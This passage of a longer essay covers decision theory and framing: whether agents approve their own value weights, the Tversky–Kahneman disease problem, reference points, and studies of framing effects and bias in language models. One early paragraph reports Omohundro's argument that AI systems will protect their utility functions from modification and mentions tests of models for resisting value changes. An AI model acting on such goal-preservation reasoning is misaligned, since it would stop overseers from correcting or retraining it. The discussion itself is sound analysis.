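A successor that maximizes V_w therefore does at least as well, judged by w, as a successor that maximizes anything else. The same holds for expected values if both successors would have the same beliefs. The result also applies to Caligula and the fanatic. An agent's approval of its own weights is thus no evidence that they are good, because an agent with any other weights would approve of its own in the same way.

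The argument applies only to an agent that starts with a single V_w. The two-town agency in the first example, which favoured A with medicine and B with rescue teams, doesn't have one. Its medical staff would design a successor that favours A, and its rescue staff would design one that favours B. Its bias is therefore easier to change before the agency makes its rates consistent than afterwards, when the whole agency would have the same reason to keep them.

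*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) makes a similar argument about AI systems. A system that chooses its actions by their expected utility will also judge changes to itself that way, using its current utility function. Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books, and an arsonist who wants to alter it so that it enjoys burning them. The agent can foresee that its future self would destroy books, which is terrible by its present values, so it has a reason to prevent the change. He concludes that almost all such systems will protect their utility functions from modification. He calls this a "drive", meaning a tendency that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it. Researchers have since tested language models, including GPT-4o, for resistance to changes in their values.

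*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) describes an AI system that revises its goals as following a path through the space of possible goals, and considers where such paths could end. If intelligence can go with almost any goal, most points are possible endpoints. If there is an objectively true morality that every superintelligent system would adopt, there is only one endpoint. There might also be a limited number of endpoints, or there might be none, in which case the system would keep revising its goals forever. If the number is limited, the designers couldn't give the system just any lasting goal they liked. They would need to work out which endpoints were desirable and start the system close enough to one of them for its revisions to lead there.

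The self-approval argument implies that every set of weights is an endpoint, but it assumes that the agent is right about the facts, is sure of its values, and cares only about outcomes such as who survives. It also assumes that the successor's weights affect those outcomes only through the plan the successor chooses. If any of these assumptions fails, the agent may have reason to change its weights.

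### When an agent has reason to change its weights

**Factual errors.** Suppose the agency cares about years of life and weights a life in A three times as heavily as a life in B because, according to its records, survivors live another 30 years in A but 10 in B. If the records are wrong and survivors in both towns live another 30 years, the middle plan saves 2,700 years and the plan that favours A saves 2,100. The agency should therefore want a successor that corrects the records and gives both towns equal weight per life. It still cares about years of life, and the self-approval argument still applies to that concern.

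Correcting an error doesn't always reduce a bias, though. If survivors in B actually lived only five more years, the rate would rise to six to one. And correcting errors can't help with Caligula, who by definition has his facts right.

**Uncertainty about values.** Suppose the agency thinks the right weights are equally likely to be 3:1 or 1:3. Averaging the two columns gives the middle plan an expected value of 180 and each of the others 140, so without further information the agency would choose the middle plan. But if an inquiry could establish the right weights before the successor had to choose, a successor that adopted the inquiry's findings would achieve 190 either way. The agency should prefer that successor, even though it doesn't know what weights the successor will end up with.

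Such an agency can be persuaded only of possibilities it already takes seriously. It gave no credence to equal weights, so its inquiry will end in a biased weighting whatever it finds. To be persuaded, it must also treat something as evidence about values, and an agent could be uncertain without having any idea what would settle the question.

**Preferences about preferences.** The agency's staff might dislike being partial, apart from any effect on the number of survivors, much as some smokers wish they didn't want cigarettes. By the staff's current weights, a successor with equal weights would achieve 180 units of value instead of 190, a loss of 10. If being impartial is worth 15 units to them, they should make the change.

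Omohundro discusses such cases among the exceptional systems that would want to modify their utility functions. His most extreme example is a system that values only the time during which its utility function is a constant zero. It has to replace its present function with that constant to get anything it values, and it would then have no reason to change back. He also mentions a system with so little memory that it might delete parts of its utility function that it never expected to use.

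Preferences about preferences can also protect a bias. Chappell suggests that the fanatic might want any sympathy for Jews to be thwarted, even if he came to feel it himself. If such a fanatic could rewrite himself, he would remove whatever might one day change his mind.

**Rewards from others.** A donor might offer to pay for four more rescues in A if the agency adopts a charter with equal weights. The successor would then save 49 people in A and 45 in B. By the agency's current weights, that outcome is worth 192, compared with 190 if the agency kept those weights. The agency therefore has a reason to bind itself to weights it doesn't currently hold.

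If the donor could watch every decision, the agency would only need to act impartially. But if the donor can check only the charter, or wants a promise that will hold after the money has been spent, the agency must actually adopt equal weights. The result is more lasting than when B's council controlled the bridge to A, because the agency kept its old weights then. An agency with the new charter would use equal weights to judge any proposal to restore the old ones, so it would reject the proposal even after the donor had gone.

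Threats can work the same way. An agent that expects blackmail might rewrite itself to hate giving in more than anything the blackmailer could do, provided the blackmailer can see the change. Whoever supplies the reward or makes the threat decides which way the weights change. A donor from A could just as well pay the agency to adopt a charter that counted A ten times as much as B, and the agency's successor would defend that rate with the same argument.

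## Six hundred people and an epidemic: which reference point a coherent agent adopts

The relief agency has so far contradicted itself by comparing towns at inconsistent rates. People can also contradict themselves about a single group whose members they treat alike. In the best-known case, they prefer a safe policy when they read how many people it would save, and a risky one when they read how many would die. To become consistent, they have to choose a reference point for counting gains and losses. With two groups, that choice can also determine how much a life in each group is worth.

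### The disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, gave questionnaires to students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia. One group of 152 read that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease, which experts expected to kill 600 people. They chose between Program A, which would save 200 people, and Program B, which had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody.

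Another group of 155 read the same story with different descriptions of the programs. Under Program C, 400 people would die. Under Program D, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would.

| Wording | Chose the sure program | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (A or B) | 72% | 28% |
| Deaths (C or D) | 22% | 78% |

If 200 of the 600 people survive, 400 die, so A and C appear to be the same program, and so do B and D. The students' choices show a framing effect, in which describing the same outcomes differently changes what people choose. Tversky and Kahneman observed the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

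Each student saw only one wording, so the experiment didn't show anyone contradicting themselves. But support for the sure program differed by 50 percentage points between the wordings. If the two groups were alike, at least half of the students would have chosen it under one wording and rejected it under the other. Students also had to pick one program, even if they thought the two were equal. Since both programs save 200 people on average, some students may have been indifferent and let the wording break the tie, which would not be inconsistent.

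Later studies have found the same pattern, usually in a weaker form. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) cites a meta-analysis of more than 40 studies of similar problems, in which 63% of people chose the sure option when outcomes were described as gains and 41% when they were described as losses. A study that varied the topic, the numbers and the layout found a gap of about 26 percentage points.

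Other meta-analyses measure the effect in standard deviations, and Kühberger's own, from 1998, put it at 0.31. Such averages can be too high if studies that find no effect go unpublished, but when he and a colleague corrected for this in 2018, the estimate rose to 0.52. A replication project that included the results of every participating laboratory found 0.60, comparable to a rise from 36% to 64%. A survey of more than 100,000 people in 49 countries found an effect of similar size. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) found large framing effects in all six models.

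### Why the wording might matter

Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal with prospect theory, which they had introduced in 1979. In this theory, people judge an outcome by the size of the gain or loss relative to a reference point. Each further gain or loss matters less than the one before, and losses matter more than gains of the same size.

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, put numbers on these ideas:

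v(x) = x^0.88 if x is a gain

v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 if x is a loss

The numbers are medians from 25 graduate students who chose between gambles for money, so applying them to lives is only an illustration. The word "saved" invites readers to count from a state in which all 600 people die, and the word "die" invites them to count from one in which all 600 live. The programs then score as follows:

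| Wording | Sure program | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200^0.88 ≈ 106 | ⅓ × 600^0.88 ≈ 93 |
| Deaths | −2.25 × 400^0.88 ≈ −439 | ⅔ × (−2.25) × 600^0.88 ≈ −418 |

The sure program scores higher in the first row, and the gamble scores higher in the second. These scores leave out prospect theory's claim that people also distort probabilities. Using the 1992 estimates for that distortion would change 93 to about 94 and −418 to about −353, so the theory would still predict the same choices.

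The reversal comes entirely from the exponent. The 2.25 multiplies both scores in the second row, so replacing it with 1 or 5 would leave the gamble ahead. The multiplier affects a choice only when a gain has to be compared with a loss, as when the agency later compares two towns.

### Whether the two wordings mean the same thing

The psychologist David Mandel argued in 2014 that the students may not have contradicted themselves. "200 people will be saved" doesn't specify what happens to the other 400, and a reader might take it to mean that at least 200 will survive. "400 people will die" might likewise mean that at least 400 will. On that reading, the sure program saves 200 or more people under the first wording and 200 or fewer under the second, so it is reasonable to choose it only under the first.

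In *Communicating numeric quantities in context*, Mandel (2015) describes giving people a similar problem about 600 people in a war-torn region and asking what they thought the number in the sure option meant. About 64% answered "at least", 30% "exactly" and 6% "at most". Only those who answered "at least" showed a framing effect. When Mandel described both options in full, with both the 200 and the 400 in the sure option, most people read the numbers as exact and the effect disappeared.

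The psychologists Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson tested this explanation on their blog (Joe and Leif, 2013, *Exactly*). In another experiment, Mandel had added the word "exactly" to the sure option, and the gap fell from 32 points to 16, though the drop was not statistically significant. Simmons and Nelson repeated that experiment with about 98 people per condition instead of 38 and found a strong framing effect despite the word "exactly". A colleague who uses the word in a yearly class exercise had found that 63% chose to save 200 people for certain, while only 25% chose to let 400 die.

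"Exactly" may not remove every ambiguity, since the description still leaves out what happens to everyone else. *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (DeKay, 2026) therefore repeated a test of full descriptions. Most earlier studies had found no framing effect with such descriptions. A 2024 study had found an effect, but only 97 of its participants saw the full descriptions under either wording. DeKay assigned extra people to the full descriptions and varied which option came first. The effect persisted in the choices of the 1,697 American adults analysed.

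Incomplete descriptions seem to explain part of the original result, though. DeKay reports that researchers can usually eliminate the effect by leaving out the part of the gamble in which nobody is saved or nobody dies, and enlarge it by mentioning only that part. Prospect theory doesn't explain this well. According to a rival account, fuzzy-trace theory, people reduce the numbers to a simple contrast. When the contrast is between "some people are saved" and "perhaps nobody is saved", they prefer the sure program because it avoids the second possibility. When it is between "some people die" and "perhaps nobody dies", they prefer the gamble.

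Mandel's objection therefore weakens the 1981 experiment as evidence of irrationality but doesn't refute the framing effect. Some people probably did read the two wordings as describing different outcomes. DeKay's result suggests that others respond to the wording even when they have all the same facts, and that their choices are therefore inconsistent.

### How a supplier could profit from the wording

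Suppose the relief agency's staff follow the value function exactly and adopt whichever reference point the wording suggests. They have a plan with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 people. A supplier provides the medicine for whatever plan they choose, and weaker plans use less of it. The supplier proposes four swaps, describing them alternately by survivors and by deaths:

| Wording | The agency gives up | The agency accepts | Average survivors afterwards |
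|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | A one-in-three chance of saving all 600 (93) | 180 saved for certain (97) | 180 |
| Deaths | 420 deaths for certain (−458) | A 72% chance that all 600 die (−451) | 168 |
| Lives saved | A 28% chance of saving all 600 (78) | 150 saved for certain (82) | 150 |
| Deaths | 450 deaths for certain (−486) | A 77% chance that all 600 die (−482) | 138 |

The figures in brackets are the values the staff assign to each plan under that wording. The staff prefer every swap, yet their chance of saving everyone has fallen from 33% to 23%. They would call the lower chance worse under either wording, so the series of swaps is a money pump.

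The trick works only if the staff don't translate one wording into the other. A form that always listed both survivors and deaths might protect them, although DeKay's participants responded to the wording even when given full descriptions. The trick also requires a supplier who knows how the staff think and wants to exploit that. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* argues that violating a norm of rationality in a laboratory doesn't show that someone will decide badly in ordinary life.

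Tversky and Kahneman got people to choose a combination of options that was worse than another available to them. They asked 150 people to make two choices about money at the same time. One was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000. The other was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Of the 150, 73% chose the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two options they rejected together give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whatever happens. When Tversky and Kahneman showed the two combinations to another 86 people, all of them chose the better one.

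### Three policies that would stop the loss

Once people see the combined gambles, they know which one to drop. The disease problem is harder, and Tversky and Kahneman say that it isn't obvious which of the two preferences to abandon. The agency could stop the supplier with any policy that depends only on n, the number of people who survive:

| Policy | Utility of n survivors | Choice in the disease problem | Certain survivors needed to beat the gamble |
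|---|---|---|---|
| Always cautious | n^0.88 | Sure program | 173 |
| Always neutral | n | Either | 201 |
| Always risk-seeking | −(600 − n)^0.88 | Gamble | 222 |

The cautious policy applies the "lives saved" attitude to every outcome, and the risk-seeking policy applies the "deaths" attitude. Each assigns a single number to an outcome, whatever its description. An agency that maximizes the expected value of that number meets the four conditions on preference and can't be money-pumped. All three policies also satisfy anonymity among the 600, since only the number of survivors matters, not who they are.

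The neutral policy saves the most people on average. The cautious agency would choose to save 190 people for certain over a gamble that saves 200 on average, and the risk-seeking agency would choose that gamble over saving 210 for certain. An agency that wants to save as many people as possible over many epidemics should therefore be neutral. But an agency might instead be especially anxious to avoid losing an entire community, or be unwilling to accept any deaths as certain. It can consistently hold either of these views about what matters.

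Tversky and Kahneman similarly object that the theory of rational choice requires people to resolve their inconsistencies but "offers no guidance on how to do so". They suggest choosing the frame that best matches how the outcome will feel when it happens. This could help someone deciding about their own money. It is less useful for the epidemic, because 200 people live and 400 die whichever frame the agency adopts, and its staff's feelings seem a poor basis for the decision. Tversky and Kahneman add that a frame can change how people experience the consequences, in which case choosing one is an ethical act.

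### Where to count from

If the agency wanted to keep thinking in gains and losses, it would need a rule that sets the reference point by the facts rather than the wording, and there are several candidates.

A coherent agent could take the present state as its reference point. All 600 people are alive today, so every death counts as a loss, and the value function favours the gamble. The agent could instead use the outcome of doing nothing, in which all 600 die, so every survivor counts as a gain, and the value function favours the sure program. Either rule would defeat the supplier, but they recommend opposite programs.

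Kőszegi and Rabin (2006), in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, propose that people compare outcomes with what they recently expected. An employee who expected a salary of $60,000 and gets $50,000 will feel a loss, even if she earned less before. They point out that in most experiments that seem to show people comparing outcomes with the present state, participants probably expected that state to continue, so the two theories make the same prediction.

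Before the outbreak, the agency expects all 600 people to live, so it counts deaths as losses and prefers the gamble. After a month with the forecast, it expects them all to die, and it prefers the sure program. If it then announces the sure program, everyone comes to expect 200 survivors. Switching to the gamble would now mean a one-in-three chance of gaining 400 survivors, worth about 65, and a two-in-three chance of losing 200, worth about −159. The gamble scores −94 and the sure program scores 0, so the agency keeps the sure program. Kőszegi and Rabin would also count the value of the survivors themselves, but this doesn't affect the comparison if every life adds the same amount, because both programs save 200 on average.

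Kőszegi and Rabin make expectations less arbitrary by requiring them to match what people would choose given those expectations, since people can partly predict their own behaviour. If several plans pass this test, people adopt the one that is best for them. Kőszegi and Rabin show that when nothing is uncertain, such people choose as they would without a reference point. Expectations influence their choices only when there is risk, as there is in an epidemic.

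Goals can also serve as reference points. Collins, in *Reference dependence*, describes two people who usually do 25 sit-ups. Sally sets a goal of 31 and Trish a goal of 39. Both stop at 35, which pleases Sally and disappoints Trish. Similarly, 200 survivors would be a success for an agency that aimed for 100 and a failure for one that aimed for 300.

Finally, the agency could use no reference point and consider only who is alive at the end. This prevents anyone from influencing it through forecasts or targets. But it doesn't determine how much risk to take, since the cautious, neutral and risk-seeking policies are all based only on final outcomes.

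### How losses can coherently count for more

Someone might object that final outcomes aren't all that matters, because a death the agency causes is worse than a death it fails to prevent. The agency can hold this view and still be coherent if it treats the baseline as part of the outcome. Kőszegi and Rabin write utility as u(c | r), where c is what happens and r is what the person compares it with. The agency would then rank descriptions such as "200 survive, where none would have survived without us", and its preferences among these could meet all four conditions.

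This is like the creature that values red balls more on Tuesdays, which is coherent if it really does care what day it is, although the agency can often explain why the baseline matters. But the defence doesn't apply to the students who chose differently under the two wordings. Both wordings describe the same disease, with the same number of people alive now and the same forecast, so c and r don't change. A student who cared about the difference between rescuing people and losing them should still have chosen the same program both times.

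If the baseline is what happens when the agency does nothing, the agency will distinguish between doing and allowing harm. Suppose a vaccine would save some people but kill one person who would otherwise have lived. For simplicity, ignore the exponent and count each rescue as 1 and each death the agency causes as −2.25. The agency would not use the vaccine to save two people, because 2 − 2.25 is negative, but it would use it to save three. An agency that counted from the present state would treat all these deaths as losses, so it would use the vaccine even to save two people, since one death is better than two.

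Many people believe that causing harm is worse than allowing it, and the first agency holds a moderate version of this view. A stricter agency might refuse to kill one person no matter how many others that would save. No finite multiplier could represent that rule, and if the agency also refused even the smallest risk of killing someone, it would violate continuity.

An agency that distinguishes doing from allowing also has to decide what counts as doing nothing. Suppose it has delivered insulin to a village every month and is thinking of sending the next delivery to a larger village instead. If doing nothing means continuing its usual work, diverting the delivery would cause deaths in the first village. If it means that staff stay at home, diverting the delivery would only end a rescue. If the answer depends on who describes the plan, the supplier could exploit the agency again.

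The baseline can also move as the agency acts, so the result of yesterday's decision might become the state from which it judges today's. For outcomes without risk, Kőszegi and Rabin prove that someone willing to exchange their reference point for something else will strictly prefer the new thing once it becomes their reference point. Nobody could therefore charge them for a swap and then charge them again to reverse it. They are more likely to keep what they already have. When outcomes are uncertain, the proof also assumes that each additional loss hurts as much as the last.

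### When one town's deaths are losses and another's are missed rescues

Suppose the agency has supplied town A for years and has only just started work in town B. It expects to keep its patients in A alive, so it records each death there as a loss. It had no plans for B, so it records each survivor there as a gain and each death as a missed rescue. If we ignore the exponent again, preventing a death in A is worth 2.25 and saving someone in B is worth 1.

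With enough medicine for either 10 people in A or 20 in B, the agency would treat the 10 in A, because 10 times 2.25 is 22.5, which is more than 20. It would switch to B only if it could save at least 23 people there. The agency therefore chooses as if each person in A counted 2.25 times as much as each person in B, though nobody there has to believe that people in B matter less, and its manual may even say that every life has the same value.

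The rate is uncertain. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion*, collected 607 estimates of how much more losses count than gains, from 150 articles, and concluded that the average is between 1.8 and 2.1, which makes 2.25 somewhat high. But including the exponent of 0.88 would raise the agency's rate from 2.25 to about 2.5, because each further rescue would add less value and more people in B would be needed to compensate. At any of these rates, the agency would refuse to give up ten people in A for 15 in B.

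What matters for the two towns is whether the agency uses the same kind of baseline for both:

| Baseline for A | Baseline for B | One life in A equals |
|---|---|---|
| Patients live | Patients live | 1 life in B |
| Patients die | Patients die | 1 life in B |
| Patients live | Patients die | 2.25 lives in B |
| Patients die | Patients live | 0.44 lives in B |

Each row is coherent if the agency applies it every time. The agency would be inconsistent if it used the third row for medicine and the fourth for rescue teams. A supplier could then exploit the inconsistency, and an auditor might tell the agency to choose one baseline for each town and keep to it. Choosing either of the first two rows would remove the bias. But the easiest way to comply might be to adopt the medical staff's reports as they stand, which would harden the bias.

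The agency may have a good reason to use different baselines. If it promised to supply A, and people there turned down other help because of that promise, abandoning them is worse than never having started. But if the agency happened to reach A first, its baseline gives people in the neglected town less weight than people who already have a supply. A rule that "people we already serve count for more" would meet Hare's requirement of universalizability but violate anonymity, like the rule that favoured people near headquarters.

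### Schelling's tax exemption

The economist Thomas Schelling used an example from tax policy to show his students how a default can affect their sense of fairness. As the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians retells it, he explained that families get a standard tax exemption for each child and asked whether the exemption should be larger for the rich than for the poor. Almost all the students said no. He then pointed out that the tax code could have treated two children as normal and imposed a surcharge on families with fewer. Most people feel that the childless poor should pay a smaller surcharge than the childless rich.

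These answers conflict, which is easier to see with actual tax bills. The figures are invented, and one child replaces Schelling's two:

| | Tax with no children | Tax with one child | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich couple | $30,000 | $28,000 | $2,000 |
| Poor couple | $3,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 |

A tax schedule can look unfair or fair depending on whether we treat having children as normal, even though every household pays the same amount either way. If we treat having no children as normal, the government gives rich parents a $2,000 reduction and poor parents only $1,000, which looks unfair. If we treat having a child as normal, it charges the childless rich an extra $2,000 and the childless poor only $1,000, which looks fair.

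Let d_R be the difference between the two bills for rich couples, and d_P the difference for poor couples. The students' first answer requires d_R to be no larger than d_P, while their second requires it to be larger. No tax code can do both, so anyone who gives both answers has to change at least one.

In FREE Policy Briefs' version, the students tended to think that a poor family should get at least as much as a rich one for its first child. A government that always counted from having no children could follow that view consistently by making d_P larger than d_R. If it needed to raise the same total from poor couples, those without children would pay more. A government that always counted from having a child could just as consistently make d_P smaller than d_R, and poor parents would then pay more. Both governments would be trying to help the poor, but the default would determine whether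 poor parents or poor couples without children benefited.

They could avoid the default by asking how much each of the four kinds of household should pay in total. They would then have to decide how much a child adds to the needs of a rich family and of a poor one. Either way of describing the tax lets them skip that question, because it makes one kind of household look normal and draws attention to what the other gains or loses.

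## The epidemic problem put to language models

A relief agency might ask a language model to choose between a program with a certain outcome and a gamble, and its staff could describe the same outcomes by counting survivors or by counting deaths. If the model chooses the sure program when they count survivors and the gamble when they count deaths, it repeats the pattern from the original experiment on students. Models are easier to test in one way, because researchers can ask a model the same question many times with no record of its earlier answers.

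### Four emergencies, each worded two ways

Chandramouli and Gernand, who found large framing effects in six models, used four scenarios. A disease threatens 600 people, a storm threatens 600 units of city equipment, a wildfire threatens 600 hectares of forest, and an organization may lose a $600,000 fund. In each, a safe option keeps one third of what is at stake, and a risky option keeps everything or nothing. The risky option has a one-in-three chance of success for the disease and the storm, and a chance between 10% and 50% for the other two. Each scenario has a gain version and a loss version. For the disease, "200 people are saved for certain" becomes "400 people will die for certain".

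The models made 11,519 choices in all, including choices on paraphrased versions. Before choosing, a model could open up to two, three or four of seven cards, which gave details such as each option's cost, timing and worst case. In a further condition there were no cards. The table shows how many percentage points less often each model chose the safe option under loss wording, based on about 120 answers per wording:

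| Model | No cards | 2 cards | 3 cards | 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

Most of the variation came from the loss versions. Without cards, GPT-4.1 chose the safe option every time under gain wording but only 38% of the time under loss wording.

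This doesn't yet show that anyone could exploit the models. They had to answer A or B, so in the disease and storm scenarios they may have been indifferent and let the wording break the tie, like some of the students. Raising the safe option to 210 survivors would test this. A model that still gambled under loss wording but refused the same gamble under gain wording could be exploited through the kind of swaps the supplier offered.

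### What reading more did

In every model, the gap was smaller with two cards than with none. But Chandramouli and Gernand had decided in advance that a gap would count as small only if its whole margin of error lay within 10 points, and the only results with cards that met that standard were GPT-4.1's with four cards and Qwen3's with two. Qwen3's gap then grew from 2 points to 10 as the limit rose. GPT-4o-mini's grew from 36 to 66, exceeding its gap with no cards.

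Chandramouli and Gernand caution that a change of format may explain part of the drop in the gap between no cards and two. Without cards, a model answered at once, whereas with cards it first chose what to read. The format was the same for two cards and four, so it can't explain why the gap shrank by 7 to 13 points between them in four of the models.

The other difficulty is that most of the cards favour the safe option. In the disease scenario, for example, the gamble takes effect two weeks later and has unknown side effects. A model that tends to gamble under loss wording would therefore receive mostly reasons against gambling, and might switch to the safe option even if it were still as sensitive to wording as before.

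This makes it hard to tell which policy the more consistent models had adopted. With four cards, GPT-4.1 chose the safe option 100% of the time under gain wording and 96% under loss wording, which looks like the "always cautious" policy. It may have started to measure every outcome against a baseline in which all is lost. Or it may have been neutral about risk and followed the cards' advice. If the cards had favoured the gamble, it might have chosen the gamble just as consistently.

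Almost all of the remaining gap in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o came from the disease scenario worded in deaths. With cards, the two models chose the safe option in 73% and 66% of runs of that scenario, respectively, and in at least 96% of runs of every other scenario. They may have recognized a famous problem from their training data or reacted to the mention of people dying. Mandel's objection about incomplete descriptions applies here too, but the worst-case card gives the outcome for the other 400 people, and both models opened it in most runs.

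Chandramouli and Gernand also gave 198 students the gain versions of the disease and fund scenarios and the loss versions of the other two. When students opened at most one card before deciding, they chose the safe option 69% of the time under gain wording and 49% under loss wording. When they opened more, there was no clear difference. But students chose how many cards to open and always saw the gain scenarios first, so the number of cards may not explain these results.

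All six models answered without reasoning first, and the researchers switched off Gemini's thinking step to ensure this. Several of the models were also old by the time of the tests in November 2026. The three from OpenAI dated from July 2024 to April 2025.

### Models trained to reason

Models that reason before answering may behave differently. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models on choices between gambles for money and found two clusters. Reasoning models, such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, came close to maximizing the expected payoff and were largely insensitive to the order of the options and to whether the gambles involved gains or losses. Conversational models, such as GPT-4.1, were sensitive to both. Comparisons between pairs of open models that differed mainly in their training suggest that training in mathematical reasoning accounts for much of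 the difference.

However, the framing test in this study is not the epidemic problem. Ge and colleagues made the loss version by turning each win into a loss of the same size, which changes the outcomes as well as the wording. They scored a model as consistent if it reversed its choice. One of their pairs was an 80% chance of $5,000 against $3,500 for certain. Three kinds of agent would score as follows:

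| Agent | When the sums are wins | When the sums are losses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes expected payoff | Gamble | Certain loss | Consistent |
| Cautious about gains, risk-seeking about losses | Certain win | Gamble | Consistent |
| Always cautious | Certain win | Certain loss | Inconsistent |

The second agent gets full marks despite having the attitudes that prospect theory uses to explain the students' reversal, while the third gets none even though it could be perfectly coherent. How closely reasoning models tracked expected payoffs is therefore better evidence about them. A model that calculates expected payoffs has no reason to prefer a program because of its wording. In the epidemic problem, though, the programs have equal expected payoffs, and how these models choose between equal options is a separate question.

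### When a model may answer "uncertain"

People asking for advice don't usually limit the answer to A or B. For *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal claims, in which a person is considering a risky step such as starting a treatment. They gave the odds either as, say, a 60% chance of success or as a 40% chance of not succeeding. Seven models could recommend the step, advise against it or answer "uncertain".

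The advice changed category in 32.4% of the 6,644 groups of questions for which the researchers had complete answers. Only 42 groups, or 0.6%, went from yes to no or the reverse. In 1,301 groups the advice went from uncertain under gain wording to no under loss wording, and in another 681 it went from yes to uncertain. When the advice changed, loss wording usually made it one step more negative. If the models had been unable to answer "uncertain", some of those steps might have appeared as complete reversals, so the forced choice in the epidemic problem may exaggerate the inconsistency.

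The rate ranged from 21.6% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63.3% for GPT-4o-mini. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is in the reasoning cluster in Ge and colleagues' study, changed its advice in 32.6% of groups, so reasoning evidently doesn't prevent wording effects in every kind of task. Chance variation doesn't explain the changes. In a follow-up with three models and more conversational wording, answers disagreed 7.1% of the time when the same question was repeated and 34.3% of the time when it was reworded.

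Zhang and colleagues then tried to remedy this by stating both probabilities every time. Changes of category fell from 34.2% to 6.7%, about the level of chance variation. Telling the model to work out both probabilities itself reduced them only to 22.8%.

The remedy makes the two questions nearly identical, so it is not surprising that the answers agree. A low rate of disagreement doesn't show whether the models moved towards the bolder advice they gave under gain wording or the more negative advice under loss wording. Zhang and colleagues warn that a model can give stable but inappropriate advice.

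### Whether wording changes who is favoured

None of these experiments compares one group of people with another. Lim, Kim and Whang (2026), in *DeFrame*, tested whether the wording of a question changes how biased a model appears. In one test, the model reads a short story, such as one in which only a man and a woman stay behind after a party, and is asked either who was acting calmly or who was acting irrationally. Nothing in the story settles this, so the right answer is that one can't tell. Scores run from −100 to 100 and are positive when the answers follow a stereotype and negative when they go against it.

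Among eight fairly small models, bias was on average about twice as large under negative wording. Lim and colleagues define the framing gap as the score under positive wording minus the score under negative wording. A gap of zero means only that the two scores are equal, and they could both be 0 or both be 50. Three of their results illustrate this:

| Model and topic | Positive wording | Negative wording | Size of the gap |
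|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, disability | −13.3 | 28.1 | 41.4 |
| Mistral 7B, age | 31.4 | 36.0 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, race | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Mistral's answers about age are far more consistent than Llama's about disability, but they follow the stereotype under both wordings, so someone who looked only at the gap between wordings would find little wrong with them.

These scores measure stereotyping, not the weight a model gives to someone's welfare. Another of the tests comes closer to measuring that weight. It varies a person's sex and race in decisions about, for example, kidney transplants and insurance claims. Lim and colleagues asked models whether to approve a claim and, separately, whether to reject it. They then compared the odds of a favourable decision across groups.

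Gemma 3 12B gave non-binary people odds about 24% higher than men's when the question was worded positively and about 22% lower when it was worded negatively. Like the two-town agency, it favoured different groups in different contexts. Llama 3.1 8B favoured non-binary people under both wordings, with odds 28% and 35% higher than men's.

The squared-change rule would make each model consistent by averaging its two results on a logarithmic scale. This would nearly remove Gemma's bias, leaving its odds almost equal, but would harden Llama's, leaving its odds about 31% higher for non-binary people.

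### Correcting the wording and correcting the bias

Lim and colleagues propose a correction method, also called DeFrame, in which the model answers the question, rewrites it with the opposite wording, writes a guideline for answering both versions, and revises its first answer to follow the guideline. On the stereotype questions, the method reduced the framing gap by 92% and the bias score by 93% on average.

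Consistency alone may not have removed the bias, because the instructions for the guideline also require that a person's sex, race or age never affect the answer, and that the model say "unknown" if the evidence is insufficient. The method therefore imposes impartiality along with consistency.

Lim and colleagues also added the parts one at a time, which helps to separate the two. For Llama 3.1 8B on questions about disability, the results were:

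| Steps included | Average bias | Size of the framing gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0 | 12.3 |
| Revise the answer to be unbiased | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Also write a guideline | 0.5 | 3.4 |
| Also consider the opposite wording | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Most of the bias had disappeared before the model considered the opposite wording, and that last step mainly closed the remaining gap. Every version of the method included an instruction to be unbiased, so the experiment can't show what consistency would have done alone. The full method was also less reliable on the yes-or-no decisions. The framing gap in the treatment of women shrank in five models but grew in three, where it had started small.

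Other general instructions can make matters worse. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) rewrote dilemmas, including choices about which patients to treat first, to stress different values, time horizons or vivid details while keeping the facts the same. Across three models, 22% to 32% of decisions changed. Some of this was ordinary instability, since plain paraphrases also changed many decisions. Telling the models to be objective raised the rate to 51% to 53%, and asking them to reason step by step raised it too. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) likewise found that prompts meant to reduce bias helped with social stereotypes but worsened errors of judgment such as honouring sunk costs. Adjusting the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text, worked better, cutting biased answers by 26% to 32%.

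Hwang and colleagues also intervened on activations, but they anchored each model to its own values. They asked the model what it bases its decisions on, recorded the activations this produced, and pushed later decisions in that direction. They also removed patterns of activation associated with urgency and vividness, and added an instruction to let core values guide the choice. The share of decisions that changed fell to between 13% and 21%. The procedure does not check whether the values are fair. If a model's values favoured one group of patients, holding the model to those values more firmly would make it favour that group however the staff worded the question.

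## Two thousand or two hundred thousand birds: repairing insensitivity to numbers

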